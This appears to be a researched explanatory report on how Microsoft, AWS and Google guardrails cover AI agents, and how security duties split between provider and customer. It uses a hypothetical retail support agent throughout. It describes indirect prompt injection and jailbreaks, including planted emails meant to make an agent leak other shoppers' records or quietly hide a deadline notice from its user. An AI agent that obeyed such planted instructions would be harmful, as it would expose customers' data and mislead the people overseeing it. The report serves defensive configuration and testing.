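# Cloud providers' AI guardrails and the division of security responsibility for agents

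## How cloud security duties are divided, and what agents add

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The provider and the customer divide the work of securing what runs there, under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The same providers now host large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sell platforms on which other companies build AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other programs, over several steps. The providers also sell guardrails for these agents. Guardrails are checks outside the model that inspect text going in or out and can flag or block it. How much of an agent's security a customer can leave to guardrails depends partly on how well they work and partly on the shared responsibility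 model, which the cloud industry drew up before it sold agents.

### Infrastructure, platform and software

The division of security duties between provider and customer depends on what the customer rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three types of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage and networks, and chooses what to run on them, including the operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs the servers and the operating system, and the customer deploys its own application on them. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider supplies a finished application, such as web-based email, and the customer controls a few settings at most.

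AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" it. A company that rents a virtual server from AWS's EC2 service must install security updates for the server's operating system, maintain its own software and configure the firewall. If the company only stores files in S3, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, while the company chooses encryption options, classifies its files and sets the permissions. Some duties, such as patching, fall on both sides. AWS patches flaws in its infrastructure, and the customer patches the systems it has installed there.

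The table follows *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Individual products, especially SaaS products, can depart from this pattern.

| What needs securing | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system under the application | Customer | Provider | Provider |
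| The application itself | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| The customer's settings for the service | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data, accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The bottom row never changes. Microsoft's list of duties that customers always retain is nearly the same: data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect to the service). One practical reason is that a provider can keep a storage system running perfectly without knowing which of a bank's employees should be able to open which file.

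### What customers assumed

The division of duties needed spelling out because customers repeatedly misunderstood it. *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022) reported that organisations moving to the cloud often assumed that responsibility for security had moved with their files. It cites a 2020 survey in which only 18 percent of respondents fully understood their own share. In 2024 the NSA was still warning that customers expect more protection from the provider than they get, and so fail to act themselves.

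Cloud platforms are automated and, in NSA's phrase, "do what they're told". Nobody at the provider checks whether a command is sensible, so the platform will carry out a customer's command to open a private folder to the whole internet. According to NSA, the provider is also not responsible for noticing an intruder who exploits the customer's mistake. In a companion guide, NSA attributes many cloud breaches to misconfigurations in the part of the cloud that customers administer.

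Capital One is the standard example. The American bank had spent years closing its data centres and moving to AWS when, in 2019, an intruder obtained data on 106 million people in the United States and Canada, according to Fortune (2019). Krebs on Security (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, traced the problem in part to a misconfigured web application firewall that the bank used in its AWS operations. This kind of firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, so the control that failed was a filter that the customer had to set up correctly.

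The intruder had once worked for AWS, but AWS distanced itself from the flaw, which was the bank's responsibility, as CIO Dive explained. The US banking regulator also held the customer responsible. It fined Capital One $80 million, partly because the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before migrating to the cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *Capital One hit with $80m fine by US regulators*. The bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses" in its management of the cloud, according to the regulator's order, quoted in Fortune (2020).

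Some experts faulted AWS's technical setup, according to Fortune, including Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare. Whether or not they were right in that case, this kind of complaint is fair. A provider can make a dangerous configuration too easy to end up with, even when the customer is responsible for configuring the control.

### One request through an agent

Suppose a retailer builds a support agent on a provider's platform. The retailer is the deployer, the customer that builds or runs an agent on a provider's service. Its agent can use three tools, which are outside programs that the model operates by writing requests to them. One opens messages in the support mailbox, one looks up shoppers' records, and one sends email.

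A retailer's clerk types a request to deal with a shopper's new message about a late parcel. The platform passes this user input to the model with the retailer's standing instructions, and the model produces a tool call, a short structured request to open the message. The mail program returns the message text, which is the tool response. The platform adds that text to everything the model has already received and runs the model again. The model writes a second tool call, to the records program, which returns the shopper's address and order history. A third tool call gives the mail program the finished reply and the address to send it to, and the program sends it. Finally, the model writes its output, a line telling the clerk that the shopper has an answer.

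A guardrail can inspect text at four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. In this design, the shopper's email arrives as a tool response and the reply leaves inside a tool call, so a guardrail that inspects only what the clerk types and what the clerk finally reads will miss both emails. If the retailer had wired the agent so that each incoming email started a run as user input, the same guardrail would inspect the shopper's message. The guardrail's coverage therefore depends as much on how the deployer wires the agent as on the provider's product.

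This agent is open to two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, in this case the clerk, who words a request to make the model break its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's model families, describes jailbreaks as prompts meant to get round the model's training to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the clerk is innocent and the attacker is a stranger. The stranger sends the support address a message containing instructions for the agent, perhaps to send the stranger another shopper's record. The stranger doesn't need access to the agent, because the agent will fetch the message itself.

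The clerk may never find out about the attack. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack normally had to do harm and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. One of their 41 scenarios is close to the retailer's case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message is meant to make the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary. The log of tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice.

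### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language used to give databases commands. A visitor types text into a web form, and the database executes it as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate so that the text can never act as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that security professionals are wrong to expect an equivalent fix for language models.

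An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the retailer's instructions, the clerk's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data, and training can make the model more likely to respect the mark. But the mark is more text in the same sequence, so nothing forces the model to respect it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

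OpenAI similarly wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. Ordinary models give a word the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a mathematical rotation to the embeddings of data, so that the two kinds of text differ from the moment they enter. In tests, models modified in this way separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. However, the method does not guarantee separation, and it is unavailable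 to a retailer renting a finished model, because only somebody who can alter and train the model can use it.

### Training the model and guarding it from outside

A defence against hidden instructions can be placed in the model or around it. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Any resistance this produces applies to all text the model processes, whatever its source, and the deployer doesn't have to switch it on. A guardrail is a separate program, often a smaller model that classifies text as harmless or suspicious. Ordinary code then acts on the classification. The deployer can use the same guardrail with many different models and adjust its settings, but it works only on text that someone has routed through it.

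When OpenAI tests for jailbreaks, it attacks the model without the classifiers that surround it in production, and treats the result as a measure of one layer only. To defend against prompt injection, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on material generated by GPT-Red, an in-house model that writes attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 model called Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's attacks when they came directly through chat, but an average of 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded when they came through content that an agent processed. Days later, OpenAI reported a perfect score for a newer release of Sol on a fixed collection of known injections planted in tool output. Much of the difference is probably because this test measured only how well Sol handled old attacks.

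That objection applies less to Dziemian and colleagues' competition, because its 464 participants could invent and revise attacks as they went. Of their roughly 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. More capable models were only weakly more robust, so a deployer cannot count on an upgrade to prevent these attacks. Unlike a stranger writing to a retailer, the participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen in practice.

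An informal test of an email agent had a better result for the defence. The developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge to email an agent and extract a secret from it. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a few added rules about email, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His caution seems right, because the failures show that success was rare for those attackers against that agent, and a company that handles millions of messages has to care about rare events.

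The early evidence on guardrails is less encouraging. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in material that agents met during long technical jobs, such as changing code and installing software. Attack success ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent depending on the model, and existing guard models, which are guardrails in the sense used here, gave limited protection. Stricter wording in the agent's instructions, a cheaper measure that any deployer can take alone, did much more. It cut mean success from 58.2 to 14.3 percent in the team's comparison, though it also reduced useful work by an amount that varied by model. A support desk is a different setting, so the figures do not carry over directly.

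### Coverage, detection rate and repair

A guardrail's value to the retailer depends on which text it inspects, how often it catches attacks in that text, and who can change or repair it when it fails.

A guardrail's coverage is the text it inspects. Its detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags among those it inspects. Vendors and researchers mostly publish detection rates, and a good one can hide a gap in coverage. Suppose the support agent faces 100 attacks, 20 from users and 80 in incoming emails, which it receives as tool responses. A guardrail that flags 95 percent of attacks in user input but does not inspect tool responses will catch 19 of the 100. Raising its detection rate to 100 percent would catch one more, while extending it to the emails would catch 40 more, even if it flagged only half the attacks there.

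Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose the mailbox receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them malicious, and the guardrail flags 90 percent of the malicious ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 ordinary messages from shoppers. Someone has to read all the flagged messages, or those shoppers get no answer. False alarms are the usual reason to loosen a guardrail's settings, so deployers need the false positive rate published alongside the detection rate.

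Attack success rates also need careful reading, because each study uses its own definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark gave a mean rate of 19.6 percent when a language model judged the results and 15.4 percent with fixed checks. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it did its damage but showed in the final answer. When a guardrail is tested alone, "success" may mean only that the guardrail missed an instruction that the model behind it might have ignored anyway.

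The old division of duties still applies to repairing a hosted guardrail. The provider builds, updates and fixes it, as it does the operating system in a platform service. The retailer can send the guardrail test messages and count the misses, but it cannot retrain the classifier. It may be able to adjust the guardrail's settings or switch it on at another intervention point, if the product offers one. Responsibility for the outcome is divided differently. Microsoft, for example, takes charge of "platform-level safeguards" but leaves customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection risks.

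Most of the fixes the retailer can still make are changes to what the agent can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. With the support agent's tools, an attacker could search all the shoppers' records and send mail in the company's name. David C favours using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, on the principle that an agent handling someone's message should have no more privileges than that person. The records tool would then return only the file of the shopper who wrote in, however persuasive the message, and the retailer could make that change without waiting for the provider.

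## Microsoft Foundry: what its guardrails inspect in an agent

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, use Microsoft Foundry to rent AI models and build agents on them. Its Foundry Agent Service runs the agents. In July 2026 Microsoft promised controls "at every stage of agent execution" on its product page, and Foundry offers a check at each of the four intervention points. A retailer could inspect both the email that reaches its support agent and the reply the agent sends. But both checks are off by default, and according to Microsoft's spring 2026 documentation, neither check works with certain ways of connecting a mail program to the agent.

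### Risks, intervention points and actions

A guardrail in Foundry is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the intervention points where Foundry checks for it, and the action to take on a match. For example, a control might check tool responses for hidden instructions and block them. Foundry detects matches using classification models from Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service.

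The table combines the risks listed in Microsoft's overview of guardrails with its default policies for text models, both as of June 2026. "Protected material" means known copyrighted text or published code. A groundedness check tests whether an answer follows from the documents supplied to the model.

| Risk or treatment | Available for agents | On by default for text models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Yes | Yes, at the medium threshold |
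| User prompt attacks (jailbreaks) | Yes | Yes |
| Document attacks (indirect prompt injection) | Yes | Not listed |
| Spotlighting (marking outside text as less trusted) | No | No |
| Protected material | Yes | Yes |
| Groundedness | No | Not listed |
| Personal information | Yes | Not listed |
| Task adherence (does the action fit the request?) | Yes | Not listed |

A control on a model can annotate or block. Annotating attaches the classifier's finding to the response and lets the text through, so a customer can count false alarms on real traffic before blocking anything. For agents, the overview lists only the combined action, "annotate and block."

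A block stops the agent as well as the flagged content. According to Microsoft's April 2026 description of the intervention points, a match in a tool call prevents the call, and the agent then does nothing until the user writes again. A match in a tool response stops the agent immediately and keeps the suspect content out of its memory. Stopping is sensible when the match is correct, but at the 1 percent false positive rate assumed earlier for the retailer's mailbox, it would also halt work on about 100 ordinary messages a day.

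To reduce false alarms, Microsoft advises customers to switch from blocking to annotating, or to consider exempting trusted sources from the document check. Neither helps the retailer much, because agents have no annotate-only setting and a public mailbox has no trusted senders. If the false alarms persist, Microsoft refers customers to Azure support in the overview.

Delay is a weaker reason to leave checks out. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. The support agent makes three tool calls and gets three responses, if the mail program confirms that it sent the reply. With the clerk's request and the final answer, that makes eight inspections, which add less than a second in total.

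### What Prompt Shields looks for

Prompt Shields is Foundry's defence against jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. According to Microsoft's June 2026 description, it has two separate checks. The check for user prompts runs only on user input and looks for attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations meant to confuse the model, personas without restrictions, and encoded requests.

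The document check looks for indirect prompt injection and can run on user input and tool responses. Besides the tricks already listed for user prompts, Microsoft names commands to falsify or hide information, steal or delete data, break into systems, commit fraud, spread malware or disable the service.

Microsoft's example of a document attack orders the system to announce a security breach on the company's blog, while its harmless example is an apology with a link. Messages to a shop's support mailbox are harder to classify because real customers also write to ask the shop to do something. A request to change a delivery address may come from the customer or an impostor, and a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell which. The list of categories also does not show how often Prompt Shields recognises each one. Only tests can establish that, including tests by people who try to evade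 it.

Spotlighting marks an outside document as less trustworthy than the user's prompt, without trying to detect anything in it. Foundry does this by rewriting the document in base-64, a reversible encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded text is longer, which raises costs and can push a large document past the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its replies, which can confuse users. In June 2026, spotlighting was off by default and available only through Chat Completions, an interface for calling a model directly. Spotlighting is a stronger version of the marks that David C discussed, and the same objection applies.

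### The defaults, and what a developer must add

The June defaults suit a chatbot better than an agent. They cover prompts and completions, the text a model receives from a user and the text it returns. The only default check for attacks is the jailbreak check on prompts. An agent that reads strangers' email has more need of the document check, which someone must add because the defaults don't include it.

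Microsoft is also stricter about offensive content than about attacks. According to its May 2026 configuration guide, ordinary customers cannot delete the controls for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence on user input and output. They can only change the settings, and they need Microsoft's approval to turn the controls off. The guide calls Prompt Shields "optional", which is consistent with the jailbreak check being a default if customers may remove it. A retailer therefore needs approval to stop screening its clerks' messages for violence, but not to leave incoming email unchecked for hidden instructions.

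Microsoft trained and tested the four content classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages, so a business whose customers write in Polish or Turkish, for example, has to run its own tests.

If the retailer writes its own program instead of using Agent Service, and the program calls a Foundry model through Chat Completions, the safety system examines the latest user message. To get a document check, the developer must put the email between special document tags and escape its punctuation so that the system can parse it. Without the tags, the check has no document to examine. The developer could also choose the wrong version of the interface, because the guide recommends a general-release version from February 2024 for production but says that detecting indirect attacks requires a preview version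 from April 2024 or later.

### Which agents and which tools

In June 2026 the overview described agent guardrails as a preview, meaning that Microsoft had released them for trial before general availability, under separate contract terms. They worked only for agents developed in Foundry Agent Service. A company can use Foundry's Control Plane, a management console, to register agents built elsewhere, but the guardrails did not cover those agents.

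In *Day 22｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026), a pseudonymous developer writing in Chinese, checked the documentation as of 3 August and found that model guardrails were generally available, while agent guardrails and the two tool checks were still in preview. Brady's (2026) summary of the product's autumn releases, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, dated 24 November, lists guardrails with custom rules as being in private preview and does not include agent guardrails among the features that had reached general availability.

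The choice of tools can matter more than the preview label. Foundry inspects a tool call or tool response only if the customer has configured a control there and the tool itself supports moderation. In April 2026 Microsoft listed eight tools that did:

- Azure AI Search, SharePoint Grounding and Fabric Data Agent, which find company information
- Bing Grounding and Bing Custom Search, which search the web
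- Browser Automation, which operates web pages
- Azure Functions, which runs a customer's own small programs
- OpenAPI, which connects to outside services through a standard description of their interface

For any other tool, the controls "won't take effect". The customer can still add them to the guardrail, so it may include a check on tool responses that never runs for the tool the customer most needs to check.

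The retailer could probably connect its mail program through OpenAPI or Azure Functions and get the checks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, is a more fashionable choice, but it is missing from the April list. 大魔術熊貓工程師 likewise warned in August against assuming that guardrails cover MCP servers or a developer's own Python functions. Meanwhile, Microsoft has been steering customers towards MCP. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Jeff, 2026) describes Toolboxes, a feature that makes tools reusable through one managed MCP endpoint. Microsoft may have extended moderation to that route since April. A deployer should confirm this with a harmless test message before relying on it, because a tool that Foundry does not inspect looks the same from outside as one that returns only clean text.

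### When an agent's guardrail replaces its model's

An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's. A guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. In an example from Microsoft's overview, the model has a violence control set to High on user input and output. The agent has its own violence control set to Low at those two points, with no control on tool calls or tool responses.

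Foundry then applies only the agent's settings. It scans the user's request and the final answer for violence at the Low threshold, but not the agent's tool calls or their results. A violent passage in a fetched document can therefore reach the model without being scanned.

The same rule applies to the check for document attacks, which matters more to a parcel desk than scanning for violence. Suppose the retailer's security team adds the document check to the model's guardrail, and a developer later creates a guardrail for the support agent to screen for personal information. If the new guardrail lacks the document check, the agent loses it, although the model's settings still show it. Software engineers often expect a local setting to add to a general one, so the developer could remove this defence without realising it.

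According to the May configuration guide, a developer calling a model directly can name a different guardrail in a single request, overriding the model's guardrail for that request. Creating a guardrail requires a senior role in the Foundry account, but whoever writes the calling program can choose among the existing ones.

The violence example also shows how easily a customer can misread the thresholds. Low flags content of low severity and above, so it catches the most, while High flags only the most severe content. The overview reverses this, labeling Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", and its troubleshooting advice attributes wrongly blocked text to a High setting. The configuration guide likewise advises customers to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds".

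A comment in the guide's sample code supports the reading that Low is the strictest setting, because it describes a filter that blocks medium and high severity content but allows low severity content. In the violence example, the agent is therefore stricter than its model about user input, but a customer who trusted the labels would conclude the opposite. This mistake doesn't weaken the defence against prompt injection, because the attack checks have no severity levels.

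### The support agent under these rules

Suppose the retailer builds its agent in Foundry Agent Service, picks a model with the default guardrail and changes nothing. The table traces the clerk's request about a late parcel through that agent and two versions with added controls. It uses the default list from June 2026 and the tool list from April.

| Text in the run | Defaults only | Tool controls added, tools on Microsoft's list | Same controls, tools connected through MCP |
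|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request (user input) | Offensive content, jailbreaks | Offensive content, jailbreaks | Offensive content, jailbreaks |
| Shopper's email (tool response) | Nothing | Document attacks | Nothing |
| Record lookup and outgoing reply (tool calls) | Nothing | Task adherence | Nothing |
| Final line to the clerk (output) | Offensive content, protected material | Offensive content, protected material | Offensive content, protected material |

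With the default settings, Foundry inspects neither the shopper's email nor the reply. The situation in the right-hand column is worse in one respect, because the retailer has done the configuration and may believe it has the protection.

Screening for personal information is a poor fit for this agent, because its job is to look up names, addresses and orders and write to the people concerned. Blocking personal information in outgoing mail would stop any data theft, but also much of the desk's ordinary work.

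Task adherence is more promising, because it checks what the agent is about to do. Microsoft announced it in October 2025 as a remedy for "task drift", in which an agent strays from its assignment (katelynrothney, 2025, *Keeping Agents on Track*). According to Microsoft's documentation of May 2026, the check receives the conversation, a description of the available tools and the planned tool call. It returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a mismatch. The developer can then block the call or ask a person to review it.

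In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks a customer support agent how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares to change their subscription. The check flags the plan because the user asked for information and the tool would alter the account. It could also catch an injection that Prompt Shields had failed to detect. If a hidden instruction in the email led the retailer's agent to look up a second shopper, that lookup would not fit a request about one late parcel.

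However, the check depends on how clearly the user states the task. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks an assistant to write an email, and the check flags the plan to send it because the user didn't ask for that. The retailer's clerk says only to deal with the message, which might include sending a reply, issuing a refund or changing an address. A narrow interpretation of that request will hold up legitimate replies, while a broad one will let more attacks through. If clerks chose from fixed tasks, such as "answer a delivery question", the check could compare the agent's plans with a clearer request. Microsoft has tested the feature in English, and its interface returns an error for input above 100,000 characters.

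### Guided setup, company-wide rules and fixed limits

To simplify this configuration work, Microsoft (2026) released a questionnaire called Guided Guardrail Setup as a public preview on 2 June, saying it needs "no security expertise". According to Microsoft's instructions from the same month, the developer answers questions about who uses the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data, and what its tools can do. Foundry then proposes controls and intervention points, which the developer can edit before accepting.

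For the support agent, the questionnaire would lead Foundry to add the main controls it needs. Foundry would add a check on tool responses because the agent calls external tools, and task adherence because it can send email. These controls fill the gaps in the default column of the table, so even a developer who had never heard of indirect prompt injection would have a defence against it.

The first question is whether the agent serves the public or internal teams, and Foundry applies lighter controls for internal teams. The retailer's clerks are employees, so "internal" is the correct answer, but much of what the agent reads comes from the public. To account for this, the retailer has to declare in the next question that the agent also takes in outside material.

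The instructions also conflict with Microsoft's overview from the same month. The instructions say that Foundry enables spotlighting for any agent that calls external tools, while the overview says that spotlighting is not supported for agents and has no effect on them. One of the two may have been out of date. Until Microsoft reconciles them, deployers should not rely on spotlighting to protect an agent.

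Microsoft advises developers to run the questionnaire separately for each agent. For larger companies, it also offers rules that administrators set centrally. In May 2026, Microsoft described policies that require minimum guardrail controls for model deployments across a subscription, Azure's unit for billing and administration. Because an agent's own guardrail replaces its model's, an agent could still run without those minimum controls under these policies.

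By November, Microsoft's central rules covered agents, tools and network connections as well as models, according to *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026). Administrators can require protection against jailbreaks and indirect attacks, and a new dashboard is meant to confirm that the controls are "assigned, in place, and holding" across all of a company's agents. The announcement defines guardrails as "safety controls a developer configures", so the customer still configures them but has better ways to check its work. 大魔術熊貓工程師 had argued in August that a company learns little from knowing that an agent has a guardrail assigned, and that it has to compare the risks, intervention points and actions with what it intended and find out which tools the checks cover.

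Microsoft has also added controls that follow fixed rules instead of a classifier's judgement. In June 2026 it announced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that lets developers write such rules for five checkpoints: input, model, stored state, tool execution and output. A rule might block a second customer lookup in the same run, for example. The specification does not depend on any one framework, so developers can use it for agents that Foundry's own guardrails did not cover. By November Microsoft was running Foundry's guardrails on a managed engine for fixed rules, classifiers and model-based judgements, though Brady's summary listed custom rules as still in private preview.

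Another fixed limit applies to network connections. In *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress in Foundry*, Imam (2026) explains how customers can restrict the destinations a hosted agent may contact. A hosted agent runs the customer's own code on Microsoft's servers. An audit mode shows which connections the agent makes, and an enforced mode refuses those outside the policy. Brady lists these controls as generally available in November. Enforced mode would stop a hijacked agent from uploading records to an unknown website, even if no classifier noticed the attack. The agent could still email the records, because the support agent needs its mail program and the retailer would have to allow that connection.

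The developer 大魔術熊貓工程師 compares a guardrail to a roadside barrier, which may keep a car on the road but doesn't issue driving licences. In one of six test cases, an employee named Alice politely asks an agent to approve a colleague's expense claim. Nothing in the wording should trigger a content filter or attack detector. The application refuses because Alice has no authority to approve the claim, and in the developer's design no guardrail result can overturn that refusal. The developer ran the cases on simulated guardrail signals, so they test the order of decisions and not the quality of Microsoft's classifiers. The order is still right, because Prompt Shields has no information about who may approve whose expenses.

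## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor: checks around the model, not the tools

Companies rent AI models from AWS through Amazon Bedrock, and AWS sells a set of checks with it called Bedrock Guardrails. Google Cloud's counterpart to Guardrails is Model Armor. Microsoft offers tool checks as settings inside its agent service, whereas a Bedrock guardrail on a model call normally skips tool calls and tool responses. Model Armor's coverage depends on which Google product sends it the text. AWS and Google now also each sell a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools, where a customer can add the missing checks.

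### What happens during a Bedrock model call

A customer creates a guardrail, chooses its policies and names it in requests to a model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock first checks the input against all the chosen policies in parallel. If one of them blocks the input, the user gets a message the customer wrote in advance, and AWS doesn't charge for running the model. Otherwise the model answers and Bedrock checks the answer too. It can return the answer unchanged, replace it with the prepared message or mask the sensitive parts.

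AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of policy:

- content filters for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks
- denied topics, which the customer describes
- word filters, which match exact words or phrases
- sensitive information filters, which block or mask details such as addresses
- contextual grounding checks, which compare an answer with its source documents
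- Automated Reasoning checks, which test an answer against logical rules

The filter for prompt attacks matters most for an agent's security. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage, which is an attempt to extract the developer's hidden instructions. It defines all three as things a user types. In its example of prompt injection, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to act as a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. A stranger's email to the retailer doesn't fit that definition, because the stranger isn't the user. The filter may still recognise instructions hidden in the email, but only if a developer passes the email to it.

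Customers choose how strict the filter is and whether it blocks or only reports, but they can't change the models behind it. AWS updates those models automatically, so the retailer gets fixes without doing anything, but a message that passed last month may fail today. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

### Tags and fields

Developers can call a Bedrock model through two main programming interfaces, InvokeModel and Converse, and the guardrail follows different rules in each.

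With InvokeModel, the developer tags the text that the guardrail should check, and the guardrail ignores the rest. Without tags, it checks the whole prompt for everything except prompt attacks. AWS explains this exception with the example of a banking chatbot. The developer tells the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker tells it that it is a chemistry expert. These instructions look alike, so the filter needs tags to distinguish the user's text from the developer's. If the developer forgets the tags, the prompt-attack check doesn't run, but the filters for violence and insults still do, so the mistake is easy to miss.

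Tagging too little is also a risk. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes an application that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Because the documents come from "trusted sources", the developer may want to check only the user's question, which is faster and cheaper.

That is reasonable for documents only staff can edit, such as the retailer's returns policy, because an attacker would have to break into the retailer's systems to change them. But anyone can write to the support mailbox. A developer who copies AWS's pattern and tags only the clerk's request will pass the shopper's email to the model unchecked, along with any instructions hidden in it. Product reviews and old support tickets carry the same risk, because outsiders wrote them even though the retailer stores them. Before leaving a source untagged, the developer should check who can write to it.

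Converse doesn't use these tags. By default, its guardrail checks all the ordinary text in the messages, but AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists tool results, the arguments in tool calls, and the definitions that describe each tool to the model as content that no filter evaluates. Tool results become part of the model's next input, but Converse keeps them in a separate field that the guardrail skips. The guardrail would check the same email if the developer pasted it into a message as ordinary text.

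Developers can also mark parts of a Converse message for checking. AWS warns in its instructions that the guardrail then skips all unmarked text, but the same instructions include a case in which a word filter still catches an unmarked word. Deployers should therefore test their own combination of filters. Bedrock reports how much text it checked, which can help. In one AWS example, it checked 39 of 72 characters because the developer had marked the user's question but not an instruction.

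A deployer can call the guardrail directly to check text that these rules leave out. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a call that accepts any text and runs no model. The deployer's program labels the text as input or output, and Bedrock returns a verdict with any masked or replacement text. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer call that needs no guardrail set up in advance. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check but doesn't block anything.

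The table shows what each option does for the support agent.

| How the developer uses Bedrock | Is the shopper's email checked for prompt attacks? | Who blocks a flagged email? |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel, no tags | No | Nobody |
| InvokeModel, only the clerk's request tagged | No | Nobody |
| InvokeModel, email tagged as well | Yes | Bedrock |
| Converse, email returned as a tool result | No | Nobody |
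| Converse, email pasted in as ordinary text | Yes, unless the developer marks only other text | Bedrock |
| Direct call to ApplyGuardrail or InvokeGuardrailChecks | Yes, if the program sends it as input | The retailer's program |

To find out whether Bedrock masked something, a customer has to turn on a detailed trace, which contains the original names and addresses. AWS advises keeping the trace out of ordinary logs.

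### AWS's four exposures and three checkpoints

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* lists four ways in which guardrails at the model alone leave a customer exposed:

- Nothing checks the parameters of a tool call before the tool runs. For the retailer, these include the address and text of the outgoing reply.
- Data from outside, such as the shopper's email, can influence the agent without validation.
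- The agent may treat inaccurate or misleading content as authoritative. AWS mentions skewed recommendations in lending, healthcare and legal advice.
- In a system of several agents, one badly designed component can pass unsuitable content to the others.

Guardrails are least effective against misleading content. If a shopper falsely writes that a manager has already approved a refund, the message may not look like an attack. A grounding check doesn't help either, because it tests whether the answer agrees with the source, and here the source is wrong.

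AWS tells deployers to close the gaps with three checkpoints. It builds them with Strands, a toolkit for writing agents that can run a developer's own code, called hooks, at set moments. The first checkpoint inspects incoming data before the agent starts work. The second inspects the parameters of each tool call and cancels the call if the guardrail flags them. The third inspects what the tool returns and replaces flagged content with an error message. The agent can then carry on, and might tell the clerk that it couldn't read the email, whereas in Foundry a match in a tool response stops the agent.

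Each checkpoint calls ApplyGuardrail. The deployer can use a strict guardrail for web searches and another for customer records, or add simple fixed checks such as a list of allowed values. AWS supplies sample code, but the deployer has to adapt it, attach it to every agent and maintain it. AWS suggests that larger companies publish the code as an internal library so that teams don't each have to write their own.

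The sample needs some work before the retailer could rely on it. AWS describes the first checkpoint as covering user input, data from other agents and data from tool servers, but the code reads only the latest user message. At the second checkpoint, the code inspects only plain-text parameters, so tools that take lists or nested data need extra code.

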